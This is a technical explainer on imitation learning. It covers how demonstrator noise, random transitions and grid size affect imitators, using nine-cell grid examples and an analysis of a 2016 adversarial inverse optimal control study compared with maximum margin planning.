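# How demonstrator noise, random transitions and larger state spaces affect imitation learning

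## Learning to act from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns how to act from recordings of another agent, the demonstrator, doing the task. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", even when it performs the task poorly. A demonstrator can be a person steering a car, a pilot flying a model helicopter or another program. The imitator receives no score for its own attempts, so it must work out what to do from the recordings alone, including in situations that they do not contain.

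People train systems from demonstrations because they can often show a task more easily than they can define it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, a mild preference for the middle lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could write down the weights. The approach goes back at least to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. It is still heavily used, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe its simplest form as a foundation of large-scale robot control.

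An imitator usually does worse when the demonstrator is noisy, actions have random outcomes, or there are more situations to cover. A grid of nine cells is enough to introduce the few terms needed to explain why.

### A grid of nine cells

A robot stands in the bottom-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right one. The cell between them is mud.

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | dry | dry | dry |
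| **middle** | dry | dry | dry |
| **bottom** | start (dry) | mud | target |

At each step the robot tries to move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. It receives a penalty of 1 for entering a dry cell, 5 for entering the mud and 0 for reaching the target, which ends the task. The short route through the mud has a total penalty of 5. A sensible demonstrator avoids the mud by going up into the middle row, across and down again, for a total penalty of 3.

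This is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (the moves), a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the robot's earlier path. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped, and the literature uses both. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in an episode. Here H = 4 because four steps are enough to get from any cell to any other, and the way round takes all four.

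A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The matching probability is the chance that the robot moves to the cell it chose. Moves are deterministic when this probability is 1, and at lower values the other neighbouring cells share the remaining probability. With a matching probability of 0.7, a robot that tries to move up from the start lands in the mud 30% of the time, because the mud is the only other neighbouring cell. The chance that four moves in a row all go as intended is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

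The visitation distribution of a policy is how often the policy visits each state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as the probability of being in each state at a given step, averaged over all steps of the episode. With deterministic moves, the demonstrator who goes round spends a quarter of its steps in each of four cells (the start and the whole middle row) and none in the mud or the top row. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version for state-action pairs, called the occupancy measure, which gives later steps less weight. Dividing the frequency of each pair by the frequency of its state recovers the policy's action probabilities.

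### Actions, a reward, or a match of visits

Imitation methods differ in what they try to estimate. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe part of this difference as a choice between learning how the demonstrator acts and learning why.

Behaviour cloning imitates how the demonstrator acts. It treats each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as its label, then fits a policy by supervised learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which the learner picks from an allowed class the policy that disagrees with the demonstrator at the smallest fraction of recorded steps. If the policy gives probabilities, the learner usually maximises the probability of the recorded actions instead. On the grid, a cloner with a separate entry for each cell learns "up" at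 the start, "right" in the next two cells and "down" in the last. It learns nothing about the other cells. Abbeel and Ng included a learner of this kind for comparison, and it moved at random in any state without a recorded action.

Inverse optimal control estimates the reward or cost that explains the demonstrations, then plans with it by computing the policy with the lowest expected cost. Most authors call this "inverse reinforcement learning". Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers the older name because these methods normally take the transition probabilities as known, whereas reinforcement learning does not. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead reserve "inverse optimal control" for learning the map from states to actions. An imitator that has estimated the cost of mud can plan a route from the top row, even though it has seen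 no demonstrations there. However, it needs to know the transition probabilities and have a description of the world that can express the right cost.

Adversarial imitation learning tries to make the imitator visit each state as often as the demonstrator does. It can be pictured as a game in which the imitator proposes a policy and an opponent searches a set of cost functions for the one that makes the imitator look worst next to the demonstrator. The imitator then adjusts its policy to shrink that gap. If the imitator crosses mud and the demonstrator never does, the opponent puts a high cost on mud; once their visits match, no cost function separates the two. Ho and Ermon showed that inferring a cost and then planning with it amounts to choosing a policy whose occupancy measure, or pattern of visits, is close to the demonstrator's, so a learner can pursue the match directly. In *Adversarial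 Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, a 2016 grid-navigation study by Chen, Monfort and colleagues, the opponent chooses a model of the demonstrator instead of a cost function. The model must reproduce certain totals measured from the demonstrations, but is otherwise as unfavourable to the imitator as possible.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

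If every cost on the grid is zero, going through the mud, going round it and wandering about are all optimal. A zero cost therefore fits the demonstration, but it would fit any other demonstration equally well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always has more than one member, because it includes the zero reward and because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

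Features narrow the choice of costs. A feature list is a short list of numbers describing a state, from which the imitator computes a cost. Here each cell other than the target has two features, one that is always 1 and one that is 1 only in mud, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. A dry cell then costs θ₁ and the mud costs θ₁ + θ₂, so the imitator has two unknowns instead of one for every cell. The true weights are 1 and 4. The short way costs θ₁ + θ₂ and the way round costs 3θ₁, so a demonstrator who goes round shows only that θ₂ is at least 2θ₁. Weights of 1 and 40 fit just as well, and weights of 0 and 0 still fit too.

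Choosing among the remaining candidates requires a further rule. Abbeel and Ng look for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Maximum-entropy methods, which Chen and colleagues review, use the most spread-out distribution over behaviours that matches the demonstrator's feature totals.

For some purposes the imitator does not need the right weights. Expected cost is a weighted sum of expected feature totals (on the grid, how many cells the robot enters before the target and how many of them are mud), so two policies with equal expected totals have equal expected cost whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this property. If the imitator's expected totals are close to the demonstrator's, its value is also close for any weights of bounded size, even if the learner never recovers the true reward. This holds only if the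 features include what the demonstrator cares about, and only in the environment where the totals are matched. On a grid where the detour passes through ten dry cells, the robot goes through the mud with weights of 1 and 4 but takes the detour with weights of 1 and 40.

Noise makes the underdetermination worse. Suppose the demonstrator moves up, back down, and then right, through the mud, to the target. That path costs 3θ₁ + θ₂. To be optimal, it must cost no more than the direct route, θ₁ + θ₂, which forces θ₁ to zero if costs cannot be negative. It must also cost no more than the way round, 3θ₁, which forces θ₂ to zero. The only solution left is the useless one in which both costs are zero. Chen and colleagues note more generally that noisy behaviour may leave only degenerate solutions. A method for imperfect demonstrators therefore has to drop the requirement that demonstrations be exactly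 optimal and include some account of how they depart from the optimum.

### What "demonstrator noise" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and they do different damage.

*Hidden cost noise* is the part of the demonstrator's cost that the imitator's features do not describe. In the grid study by Chen and colleagues, a cell costs C(s) = θ·φ(s) + ε(s), where φ(s) is the feature list and ε(s) is a random number that stays fixed for the whole task. The demonstrator plans perfectly with the full cost, but looks noisy to an observer who sees only the features. Suppose gravel in the central cell of the nine-cell grid adds 2.5 to that cell's cost. The route around the mud now costs 5.5 and the route through it still costs 5, so the demonstrator goes through the mud every time. An imitator whose features cover only steps and mud wrongly concludes that θ₂ is at most 2θ₁, and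 more recordings of the same trip will only confirm the mistake. A cloner with one entry per cell avoids this mistake because it copies the route without inferring costs.

*Action noise* randomly replaces a demonstrator's intended actions with others. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, write the noisy policy as (1 − η)π + ην, where the demonstrator follows its intended policy π with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. With η = 0.1 and ν uniform over the four moves, the demonstrator makes the intended move 92.5% of the time and completes all four steps without a wrong action in about 73% of episodes. Action noise is easy to confuse with a low matching probability, but a demonstrator's slip is recorded as a wrong action, whereas a slippery floor produces a right action followed by an unintended state. Some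 recordings contain only positions, and the imitator may then be unable to tell the two apart.

A *Boltzmann demonstrator* chooses better actions exponentially more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is the expected total from there on if the demonstrator then acts well, and β measures how reliable it is. At the start, going up leads to a total cost of 3 and going right to a total of 5, so the odds in favour of up are e^(2β) to 1, which is even at β = 0, about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 400 to 1 at β = 3. If the mud cost 10 instead of 5, the odds at β = 1 would rise to about 1,100 to 1. Mistakes become rarer as their cost rises, so their frequency carries information about the costs. Under uniform action noise, mistakes are equally frequent whatever their cost.

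### Imitation loss and regret

Imitation loss measures how much the imitator's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's. It can be the fraction of steps at which their actions differ or, as in the 2016 grid study, the average distance between their positions at the same step. Regret is the expected total reward of a reference policy minus that of the imitator. Researchers can compute imitation loss from held-out demonstrations. Computing regret requires the true reward, so regret appears mostly in theorems and in experiments where the researchers set the reward themselves.

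Regret can be unrelated to how closely the imitator's behavior matches the demonstrator's. Suppose the mud is removed and the target is moved to the top-right corner. If the demonstrator goes up and then right, while the imitator goes right and then up, both incur the same total penalty and regret is zero. Yet halfway through they are in opposite corners, 2.8 cells apart. With the mud and the original target restored, suppose the imitator differs from the demonstrator only in the starting cell, where it goes right before continuing to the target. Its total penalty is then 2 higher in every episode. Arora and Doshi object to counting disagreements between policies for this reason, since a single state may decide whether the task succeeds.

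A regret figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which policy it is measured against. Foster and colleagues measure it against the demonstrator and stress that the demonstrator need not be optimal, so zero regret means only that the imitator does as well as the demonstrator. With action noise, the reference could be either the noisy policy that produced the recordings or the policy the demonstrator was trying to follow. An imitator that reproduces the noisy policy perfectly has zero regret against that policy but positive regret against the intended one. An imitator that learned to take the most common action in each cell could match the intended policy and outperform the noisy one. As Sriraman and colleagues point out, fitting the noisy recordings well guarantees closeness only to the noisy demonstrator. With hidden cost noise, the choice of cost matters in a similar way. The demonstrator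 who avoids the gravel is optimal by its own full cost, but by the cost of steps and mud alone it incurs 2 more than necessary on every trip.

### Where an imitator's errors lead

A learned policy influences the states on which it will later have to perform, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) observe in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, so one mistake can lead to others. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next. Bagnell illustrates the problem with a car in a video game. If the imitator steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge of the road, and the screen no longer looks like anything in the recordings of a person who kept to the middle. A second error is then more likely than the first was. On the grid, a cloner that goes up from the central cell when it should have gone right lands in the top row, where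 it has no examples. It has to guess its next move, and it has one step left with the target three cells away. Low error on the recorded states therefore does not guarantee success when the policy runs by itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, notes that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy meets.

When an imitator does worse in a noisier, more random or larger world, the drop in performance can have several causes. Part of it may come from too little data, which a few more episodes through the top row would fix. Part may come from a wrong model. An imitator whose features cover only steps and mud, for example, can't learn about gravel from any number of recordings. Part may also be unavoidable. At a matching probability of 0.7, two robots running the same policy independently will drift apart, so a loss that measures the distance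 between them stays above zero even for a perfect copy. For each experiment and theorem, we need to ask how much of the drop comes from each cause.

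## A navigation grid that varied all three factors

In a 2016 study, Chen and colleagues varied the demonstrator's noise, the randomness of the moves and the size of the world in a single simulated task. They changed one factor at a time and kept the robot, the learning methods and the score the same. The imitators' loss generally rose as each factor increased. Because of how the study measured loss, some of that rise would have appeared even for an imitator with nothing left to learn.

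### The task and the score

A robot travels from a random start to a random target on an N × N grid. Each cell's cost follows the formula given earlier, C(s) = θ·φ(s) + ε(s), with seven features in φ(s). The researchers drew each weight in θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and each ε(s) uniformly between 0 and a maximum called the "noise weight". The target has zero cost. The researchers do not say what the seven features describe. They also do not explicitly say that all tasks share one θ, but learning a single set of weights from many tasks makes sense only if they do.

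Moves and slips work as they did on the nine-cell grid. The horizon is 2(N − 1) steps, the length of the longest possible trip, from one corner to the opposite one. A robot that arrives early stays on the target for the remaining steps.

The demonstrator's noise is hidden cost noise, since it follows the policy with the lowest expected cost, ε(s) included.

The base setting uses a 9 × 9 grid (81 cells), a horizon of 16, a matching probability of 0.7 and a noise weight of 1. The researchers simulated 200 tasks, recorded one trajectory from each, trained on 100 and tested on the other 100.

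To score an imitator, they took the straight-line distance between its cell and the demonstrator's at each step, divided by the maximum loss m, added up the results over the horizon and averaged over the test tasks:

loss = average over test tasks of E[ Σₜ distance(demonstrator at t, imitator at t) / m ]

The expectation covers the slips of both robots, and the two slip independently of each other.

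### Maximum margin planning

Chen and colleagues compared their own method with an older one. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for cost weights under which the demonstrated route is cheaper than every alternative by a margin, and they demand a wider margin from alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. For each training task and each alternative, the condition is

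cost of demonstrated route + loss of alternative ≤ cost of alternative + slack.

The slack is a violation that the method permits but penalizes. The method selects small weights from those that keep the penalty low.

On the nine-cell grid from the previous section, the loss can be defined as the number of times an alternative route enters a cell that the demonstrator avoids. The route through the mud then has a loss of 1. Its total weight is θ₁ + θ₂, and that of the route around the mud is 3θ₁, so the condition is 3θ₁ + 1 ≤ θ₁ + θ₂. This rules out the degenerate solution in which all weights are zero. The smallest weights that satisfy this condition and those for the other routes are θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. These are far from the true values of 1 and 4, but a planner using them still avoids the mud.

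A large grid has far too many alternative routes to check one by one, but the method needs only the one with the lowest cost minus loss. To find it, the learner subtracts the loss from each cell's cost, which favors cells far from the demonstration, and runs any fast planner on the result. It then compares this route's feature totals with the demonstration's, raises the cost of features the route has more of, lowers the cost of the others, and repeats.

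This method worked well on the problem it was built for. Ratliff and colleagues gave the learner a satellite image and one example path that kept to the road, and it planned routes along roads in a different part of the map. When the example path stayed among trees instead, so did the planned routes. On a second map, made from laser readings, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict the next step directly. It usually picked the right step 70 to 85% of the time, but its complete paths were still poor.

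#### What hidden costs do to the margin

Suppose we add a second demonstration on the nine-cell grid. The task looks identical, but the demonstrator goes through the mud because of gravel that the features don't include. The route around the mud enters three cells that this route does not, so the new condition is θ₁ + θ₂ + 3 ≤ 3θ₁. The first demonstration requires θ₂ to be at least 2θ₁ + 1, while the second requires it to be at most 2θ₁ − 3. No weights satisfy both conditions, so slack is needed. Counting only these two routes, the total slack is 4 whenever θ₂ − 2θ₁ is between −3 and 1. The data then favor neither route, and the preference for small weights returns both weights to zero.

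Ratliff and colleagues proved that when tasks arrive one after another, the learner's total loss over n tasks grows no faster than √n, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that some set of weights meets every margin condition without slack. Usually no such set exists when costs are hidden, and they give a weaker guarantee for that case.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made the same criticism, that margin planning has trouble when the demonstrator is imperfect or the features capture only part of what matters. They tested margin planning on routes that 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers had taken. Its predicted routes shared 75.3% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 78.8% for their own probabilistic method. Margin planning did only slightly better than predicting the fastest route, which gave 72.4%.

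More data would not necessarily fix this. A method is Fisher consistent if, given the demonstrator's true behaviour and rich enough features, it finds a policy with the lowest possible expected loss. Margin methods can fail this test even when there is only one decision to make. Suppose that in situations that look the same to the imitator, the demonstrator takes route A 40% of the time and routes B and C 30% each, and that any wrong guess has a loss of 1. Give A a score that is ahead of the others by s, between 0 and 1. The margin penalty is 1 − s when the demonstrator takes A and 1 + s otherwise. If p is the share of trips that take A, the average penalty is

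p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s.

When p is below one half, scoring A any higher than the other two routes raises the average penalty. The penalty is lowest when all three routes score equally, so the method doesn't favor A, even though A is the best guess.

Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, analysed this kind of failure, and Chen and colleagues cite the result against margin planning. Liu's result applies to losses that count every error the same, but Chen and colleagues' grid experiment uses distance. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, covered losses based on distance. They proved that a margin method with more than two possible outcomes can be consistent only if, for every three outcomes, a single outcome lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Three cells in a row meet this condition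 because the middle cell lies on a shortest path between each pair. Three cells that form a triangle do not meet it under straight-line distance, and any grid contains many such triangles.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears, for any loss that is a distance, when one outcome has a probability of at least one half. This links the problem to demonstrator noise. With no hidden costs, the demonstrator's plan follows from the features, so one plan has nearly all the probability. As hidden costs grow, they spread the probability over several plans until none has half. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) adds that the condition is much harder to meet when each outcome is a whole structure, such as a route, because the number of possible outcomes becomes so large. A 5 × 5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners,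 a 9 × 9 grid has 12,870 and a 15 × 15 grid has about 40 million. Not all of these routes are likely choices, but a larger grid plausibly has more routes so close in cost that a hidden cost could change which one is best.

### Playing against the worst plausible demonstrator

Chen and colleagues start from a different question: given what the demonstrations establish, what is the worst that the demonstrator could be doing? Their learner plays a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The imitator chooses a policy to minimise the expected distance. An adversary chooses a model of the demonstrator to maximise it, subject to one restriction, that the model's expected feature totals must equal the average totals in the demonstrations. In symbols, with π̂ for the imitator's policy and π̌ for the adversary's,

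min over π̂, max over π̌ of E[ Σₜ loss(imitator at t, adversary at t) ], with E[ Σₜ φ(adversary at t) ] = demonstrated totals.

Without the restriction, the adversary could simply run away from the imitator. With it, the adversary can exploit only what the features leave open.

A 3 × 3 grid with no mud is small enough to solve by hand. The start is the bottom-left corner, the target is the top-right corner, and moves are deterministic. The six shortest routes take four moves each and enter three dry cells before the target. Suppose the demonstrated totals leave the adversary free to use any of the six. If the imitator always goes up the left edge and then along the top, the adversary goes along the bottom and then up the right edge. The two are then 1.41, 2.83 and 1.41 cells apart at the three intermediate steps, a total of 5.66. If the imitator instead tosses a coin to choose between those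 two routes, the expected total is 2.83 whatever the adversary does. The adversary can also guarantee at least 2.83 by tossing its own coin, so neither can improve on that value.

Suppose we add a feature that counts the cells visited in the top row, and the demonstrator always goes up and then across, which gives a count of 2 before the target. Only that route reaches 2, so the adversary has no other choice. The imitator copies the route, and the loss falls to zero.

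#### Solving the game

Real grids need two further steps, because the restriction on totals is awkward to handle directly and the number of policies is enormous. Chen and colleagues handle the restriction by giving each feature a weight. The adversary can then choose any policy, and it maximises the loss plus w·φ, where w is the list of weights. If its total for a feature is above the demonstrated total, the learner lowers that feature's weight, and if it is below, the learner raises it. The restriction is met when the totals match. The weights also transfer what the learner has learned to new tasks, as reward weights do in other inverse methods.

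On the base grid, a deterministic policy picks one of four moves for each of 81 cells at each of 16 steps. This gives 4¹²⁹⁶ policies, or about 10⁷⁸⁰, too many for any computer to write down a table of payoffs for every pair. The learner instead uses the double oracle method, which *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) presented for a robot that had to avoid hidden sensors.

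1. Begin with a few policies for each player and solve that small game exactly.
2. Find the adversary's best reply to the imitator's current mixture, among all policies, and add it if it improves the adversary's result.
3. Solve the enlarged game, then find and add the imitator's best reply in the same way.
4. Stop when neither player has a reply that improves its result.

Finding a best reply is an ordinary planning problem. Once the opponent's mixture is fixed, each cell at each step has a known expected distance from the opponent, which the planner treats as a reward or a cost. On the 3 × 3 grid, if both players start with only the left-and-top route, the adversary adds the bottom-and-right route and the imitator then adds it too. The process stops at the coin toss between these routes, having used only two of the six.

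McMahan and colleagues proved that the method always ends at a solution of the full game. There are finitely many policies to add, and once neither player can improve, the upper and lower bounds on the game's value meet. The proof doesn't guarantee speed, and in the worst case the method adds every policy and takes longer than solving the full game directly. In their robot problem, on a 94 × 79 grid, the method took 30 rounds and 10.5 seconds, while solving the whole problem at once took 2,835 seconds.

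#### How the mixture differs from other methods

Hidden costs matter here because they can lead a demonstrator to take different routes in tasks that look alike. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected feature totals. Any policy on the outer edge of the cloud of points is the best one for some set of weights, but a policy in the interior is never strictly best. When the demonstrator's routes vary across similar-looking tasks, its average totals tend to fall in the interior, and the methods then give different results.

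When the demonstrator's average feature values lie inside the range that policies can achieve, Abbeel and Ng's matching method can reproduce them by mixing policies from opposite extremes of that range. The averages match, but each trip may look nothing like the demonstrator's, and Chen and colleagues note that this often imitates poorly in practice. Maximum-entropy methods give every policy some probability. The adversarial learner mixes only policies that are competitive with the demonstrated one under the learned reward function.

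### What the two guarantees need

Chen and colleagues prove that their method is Fisher consistent for any loss that adds up over states. If the features are rich enough, only the demonstrator's true policy matches the feature totals, so the adversary has to play that policy and the imitator minimises its loss against the real demonstrator. Adding the top-row feature had this effect on the 3 × 3 grid.

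Seven feature totals cannot single out one policy on a grid of 81 cells, so the premise behind Fisher consistency does not hold in this experiment. Fisher consistency is a reason to expect the method to do well with plenty of data and good features, but it does not explain the results measured with 100 trajectories and seven features. Margin planning's lack of Fisher consistency does not explain them either.

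The other guarantee does not need rich features. If the adversary's allowed set of policies includes the demonstrator's true policy, the imitator's expected loss against the real demonstrator is at most the value of the game, because that value is the expected loss against the worst policy in the set. If the set includes the true policy with probability at least 1 − α, the bound also holds with probability at least 1 − α.

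The guarantee holds only if the adversary can play the true policy. The learner sees average totals from a sample of trips, and a sample average almost never equals the true expectation. With 100 trips, the typical error is a tenth of the spread between individual trips. An adversary that must match the sample totals exactly therefore usually can't play the true policy. The remedy is to let the totals differ by some tolerance. Ziebart and colleagues point out that for maximum-entropy learning, such a tolerance amounts to a penalty on large weights. A wider tolerance is more likely to allow the true policy, but it also gives the adversary more freedom, which raises the bound.

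### What the experiment found

Chen and colleagues varied one factor at a time and kept the others at the base setting. They plotted the losses with 95% confidence intervals but did not tabulate them.

| Factor | Values tested | Other settings | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probability | 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 9 × 9 grid, noise weight 1 | generally rises as moves become more random |
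| Noise weight | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 | 9 × 9 grid, matching probability 0.7 | generally rises with more noise |
| Side of the grid | 5, 7, 9, 11, 15 | matching probability 0.7, noise weight 1 | generally rises with size |

The adversarial learner had a lower loss than margin planning in all of these settings. It also performed better when the imitating robot moved differently from the demonstrator. The number of trajectories made very little difference to either method.

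The experiment changed one factor at a time, so it doesn't show how the factors combine. Hidden costs might hurt imitation more on a large grid, where there are more routes to choose between, or less when slips already scatter the robots.

The same paper includes a test with a human demonstrator, who panned a camera to follow high-school basketball games. The learners trained on 23 recorded sequences and had to predict the camera angle in 23 others. The adversarial learner had lower squared and absolute errors than several forms of linear regression. Margin planning did so badly that the researchers left it off the charts of average error. The learner had 33 features, and a human operator is unlikely to be exactly optimal for any list of that many. The result therefore fits the criticism that margin planning performs badly with imperfect demonstrators, although one dataset cannot show that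 this was the reason.

### How much of the rise any imitator would suffer

Chen and colleagues attribute the worse scores to a harder imitation task and do not break the rise down further. The independent analysis below breaks it down to find out how much of the loss would remain for an imitator that had learned perfectly.

#### Slips

Because the robots slip independently, even a perfect copy has a loss above zero. A single move in the open part of the grid shows roughly how large that loss is. Suppose both robots start in the same cell and aim the same way, and slips are spread evenly over the three other neighbours. At a matching probability of 0.7, each wrong neighbour has a probability of 0.1. The robots then land in the same cell 52% of the time, in cells at right angles (1.41 apart) 32% of the time and in opposite cells (2 apart) 16% of the time. The expected distance is 0.32 × 1.41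 + 0.16 × 2, or about 0.77 cells.

| Matching probability | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected distance of a perfect copy after one move (cells) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Best average progress per step (cells) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Steps needed for an average trip on the 9 × 9 grid | 6 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 30 |

The gap can grow over several moves, although both robots keep steering for the same target, which tends to bring them back together. How well this works also depends on the matching probability. Once both robots arrive, they stay zero cells apart for the rest of the episode. With start and target drawn at random on a 9 × 9 grid, the average trip is 5.9 cells. At a matching probability of 0.7, the robot makes at most 0.6 cells of progress per step, so an average trip takes about 10 of the 16 available steps. At 0.4 it would take about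 30, and many robots will not reach the target before the episode ends. More random moves therefore raise the floor both because each step separates the robots more and because fewer robots reach the target, where the separation ends.

But slips can't account for all of the measured loss. The vertical axis of the matching-probability plot starts at 2, so the losses are presumably all above 2, even at a matching probability of 1, where a perfect copy would score zero. The part that slips don't explain came from either hidden cost or a failure to learn.

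A perfect copy also need not have the lowest score. After one open-grid move, the demonstrator is always exactly one cell from where it started, so an imitator that could stand still would score 1.00, which beats the perfect copy's 1.16 at a matching probability of 0.4. The robots in the study cannot normally stand still, but in general an imitator can lower its expected distance by staying near the middle of the places where the demonstrator might be, even if the demonstrator never goes there.

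Statisticians who evaluate forecasts encountered this problem long ago. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews penalties that are lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. When the outcome is a single number, one such penalty is the expected distance between the forecast and the outcome, minus half the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast. The subtraction removes the reward for concentrating the forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes. The average penalty is the sum of an unavoidable part, which depends only on how uncertain the outcome is, and a part that measures how wrong the forecast is.

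The same correction works for positions on a grid. It takes the original loss and subtracts half the expected distance between two runs of the imitator and half the expected distance between two runs of the demonstrator. For a perfect copy after one move at a matching probability of 0.7, this gives 0.77 − 0.39 − 0.39, which is zero apart from rounding. If applied at every step, the corrected loss would be zero whenever the two robots have the same probability of being in each cell at each step, at any matching probability.

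#### Hidden costs

The researchers drew new values of ε(s) for each task and did not include them in the features, so an imitator cannot know them on a new grid, however many other grids it has trained on. But in the previous section's gravel example, the gravel stayed in the same place, so a cloner could learn to avoid it by copying the route.

The hidden part of a cell's cost is a uniform random number between 0 and ε, so its standard deviation is 0.29ε, or about 0.29 at a noise weight of 1 and 1.44 at a noise weight of 5. Its share of the variance in cost depends on how much θ·φ(s) varies between cells. If the seven features were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which is only a guess, the hidden part would account for about 10% of the variance at a noise weight of 0.5, 30% at 1 and over 90% at 5.

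Suppose two routes to the target each pass through eight cells that the other does not, and one route's cost is lower by 1 according to the features. Even an imitator that has learned exactly the right weights will predict that route, and it will be wrong whenever the hidden costs outweigh the difference and the demonstrator prefers the other. That happens in about 4% of tasks at a noise weight of 0.5, 19% at a weight of 1 and 43% at a weight of 5, where predicting from the features is barely better than a coin toss.

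Raising the noise weight also raises the average cost of every step, because ε(s) is never negative and averages half the weight. Going from a weight of 1 to a weight of 5 adds 2 to the average cost per step. This adds up over long detours, which should push the demonstrator towards trips with fewer steps. Such trips are probably easier to predict, so the measured effect of noise may combine more randomness in the costs with a stronger preference for short routes.

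#### The longer horizon

The loss is a sum over the horizon, which is 8 steps on a 5 × 5 grid, 16 on a 9 × 9 grid and 28 on a 15 × 15 grid. How the horizon affects the score depends on what m is. It is probably the largest possible distance at one step, which is the diagonal of the grid. It cannot be the largest possible loss for a whole trajectory, because then no score could exceed 1, and the plotted scores do.

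On that reading, the longer horizon and the longer diagonal cancel if the robots stay the same number of cells apart on average. They do not cancel if the separation grows with the grid, as it probably does. Suppose the demonstrator crosses from corner to corner along the left and top edges, while the imitator follows the bottom and right edges. With deterministic moves, this same mistaken choice of route scores 4 on the 5 × 5 grid, 8 on the 9 × 9 grid and 14 on the 15 × 15 grid. The score on the largest grid is 3.5 times the score on the smallest, although the imitator's choice is no worse.

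Random starts and targets reduce this effect only slightly. The average trip grows from 3.2 cells on the smallest grid to 10 on the largest, a factor of about 3.1. Dividing the loss by the number of steps would remove the effect, since the mistaken route would then score 0.5 on every grid. If the loss still rose with grid size after this division, that would be better evidence that large grids are harder to learn.

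The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the rise itself. Both methods had the same slips, hidden costs and horizon at each setting, so these cannot explain why one had a lower loss than the other. Part of the adversarial learner's advantage may still have come from hedging, since it optimises expected distance against an uncertain opponent and the score rewards positions between the likely routes.

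#### A control run

Separating the causes would take two extra travellers on the same test tasks, alongside the learned imitator.

| Traveller | Information used | Contents of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's own policy, run again with fresh slips | full cost, including ε(s) | slips |
| A planner with the true θ | features, plus the average of ε(s) | slips and hidden costs |
| The learned imitator | features, plus 100 training trajectories | slips, hidden costs and learning error |

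The difference between the first two rows estimates the damage from hidden costs, and that between the last two estimates learning error. If the learned imitator's loss rose with randomness while its distance from the true-θ planner did not change, random moves would have worsened the score without making learning harder.

The differences are estimates because neither extra traveller is guaranteed to have the lowest possible loss. The true-θ planner minimises travel cost, whereas the score measures closeness to the demonstrator, so an imitator that hedges between the demonstrator's possible policies could score better than the planner and show a negative learning error. The exact minimum loss could also be computed for each test task by drawing ε(s) many times, computing the demonstrator's policy for each draw, and finding the single imitator policy with the lowest average distance from all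 of them. The adversarial learner already performs this kind of best-reply calculation thousands of times.

Another check would need no extra travellers, only a combination of settings that the one-factor-at-a-time design skipped. The runs with deterministic moves (a matching probability of 1) had a noise weight of 1, and the runs without hidden costs (a noise weight of 0) had a matching probability of 0.7. If deterministic moves were combined with no hidden costs, a planner with the true weights would follow the demonstrator exactly, except where two routes are equally good. Nearly all of the remaining loss would then be learning error. Repeating the run on grids of side 5 to 15 and dividing the loss by the number of steps would show whether that error grows with the number of states.

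## Copying a demonstrator whose actions are sometimes wrong

The 2016 grid study tested hidden cost noise. The damage from action noise depends largely on what happens after a wrong action. An imitator can average out the mistakes if the demonstrator soon returns to familiar states, but if one mistake spoils the rest of the recording, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

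### What clean recordings cost

Foster and colleagues worked out how many recordings cloning needs when the imitator only has to match the policy that produced them. Their imitator chooses, from a class Π of candidate policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If Π contains the demonstrator's policy, the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories is at most of order

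log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates and n the number of recorded trajectories. The distance is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, suitably scaled, 1 when they have no trajectory in common. The horizon H does not appear.

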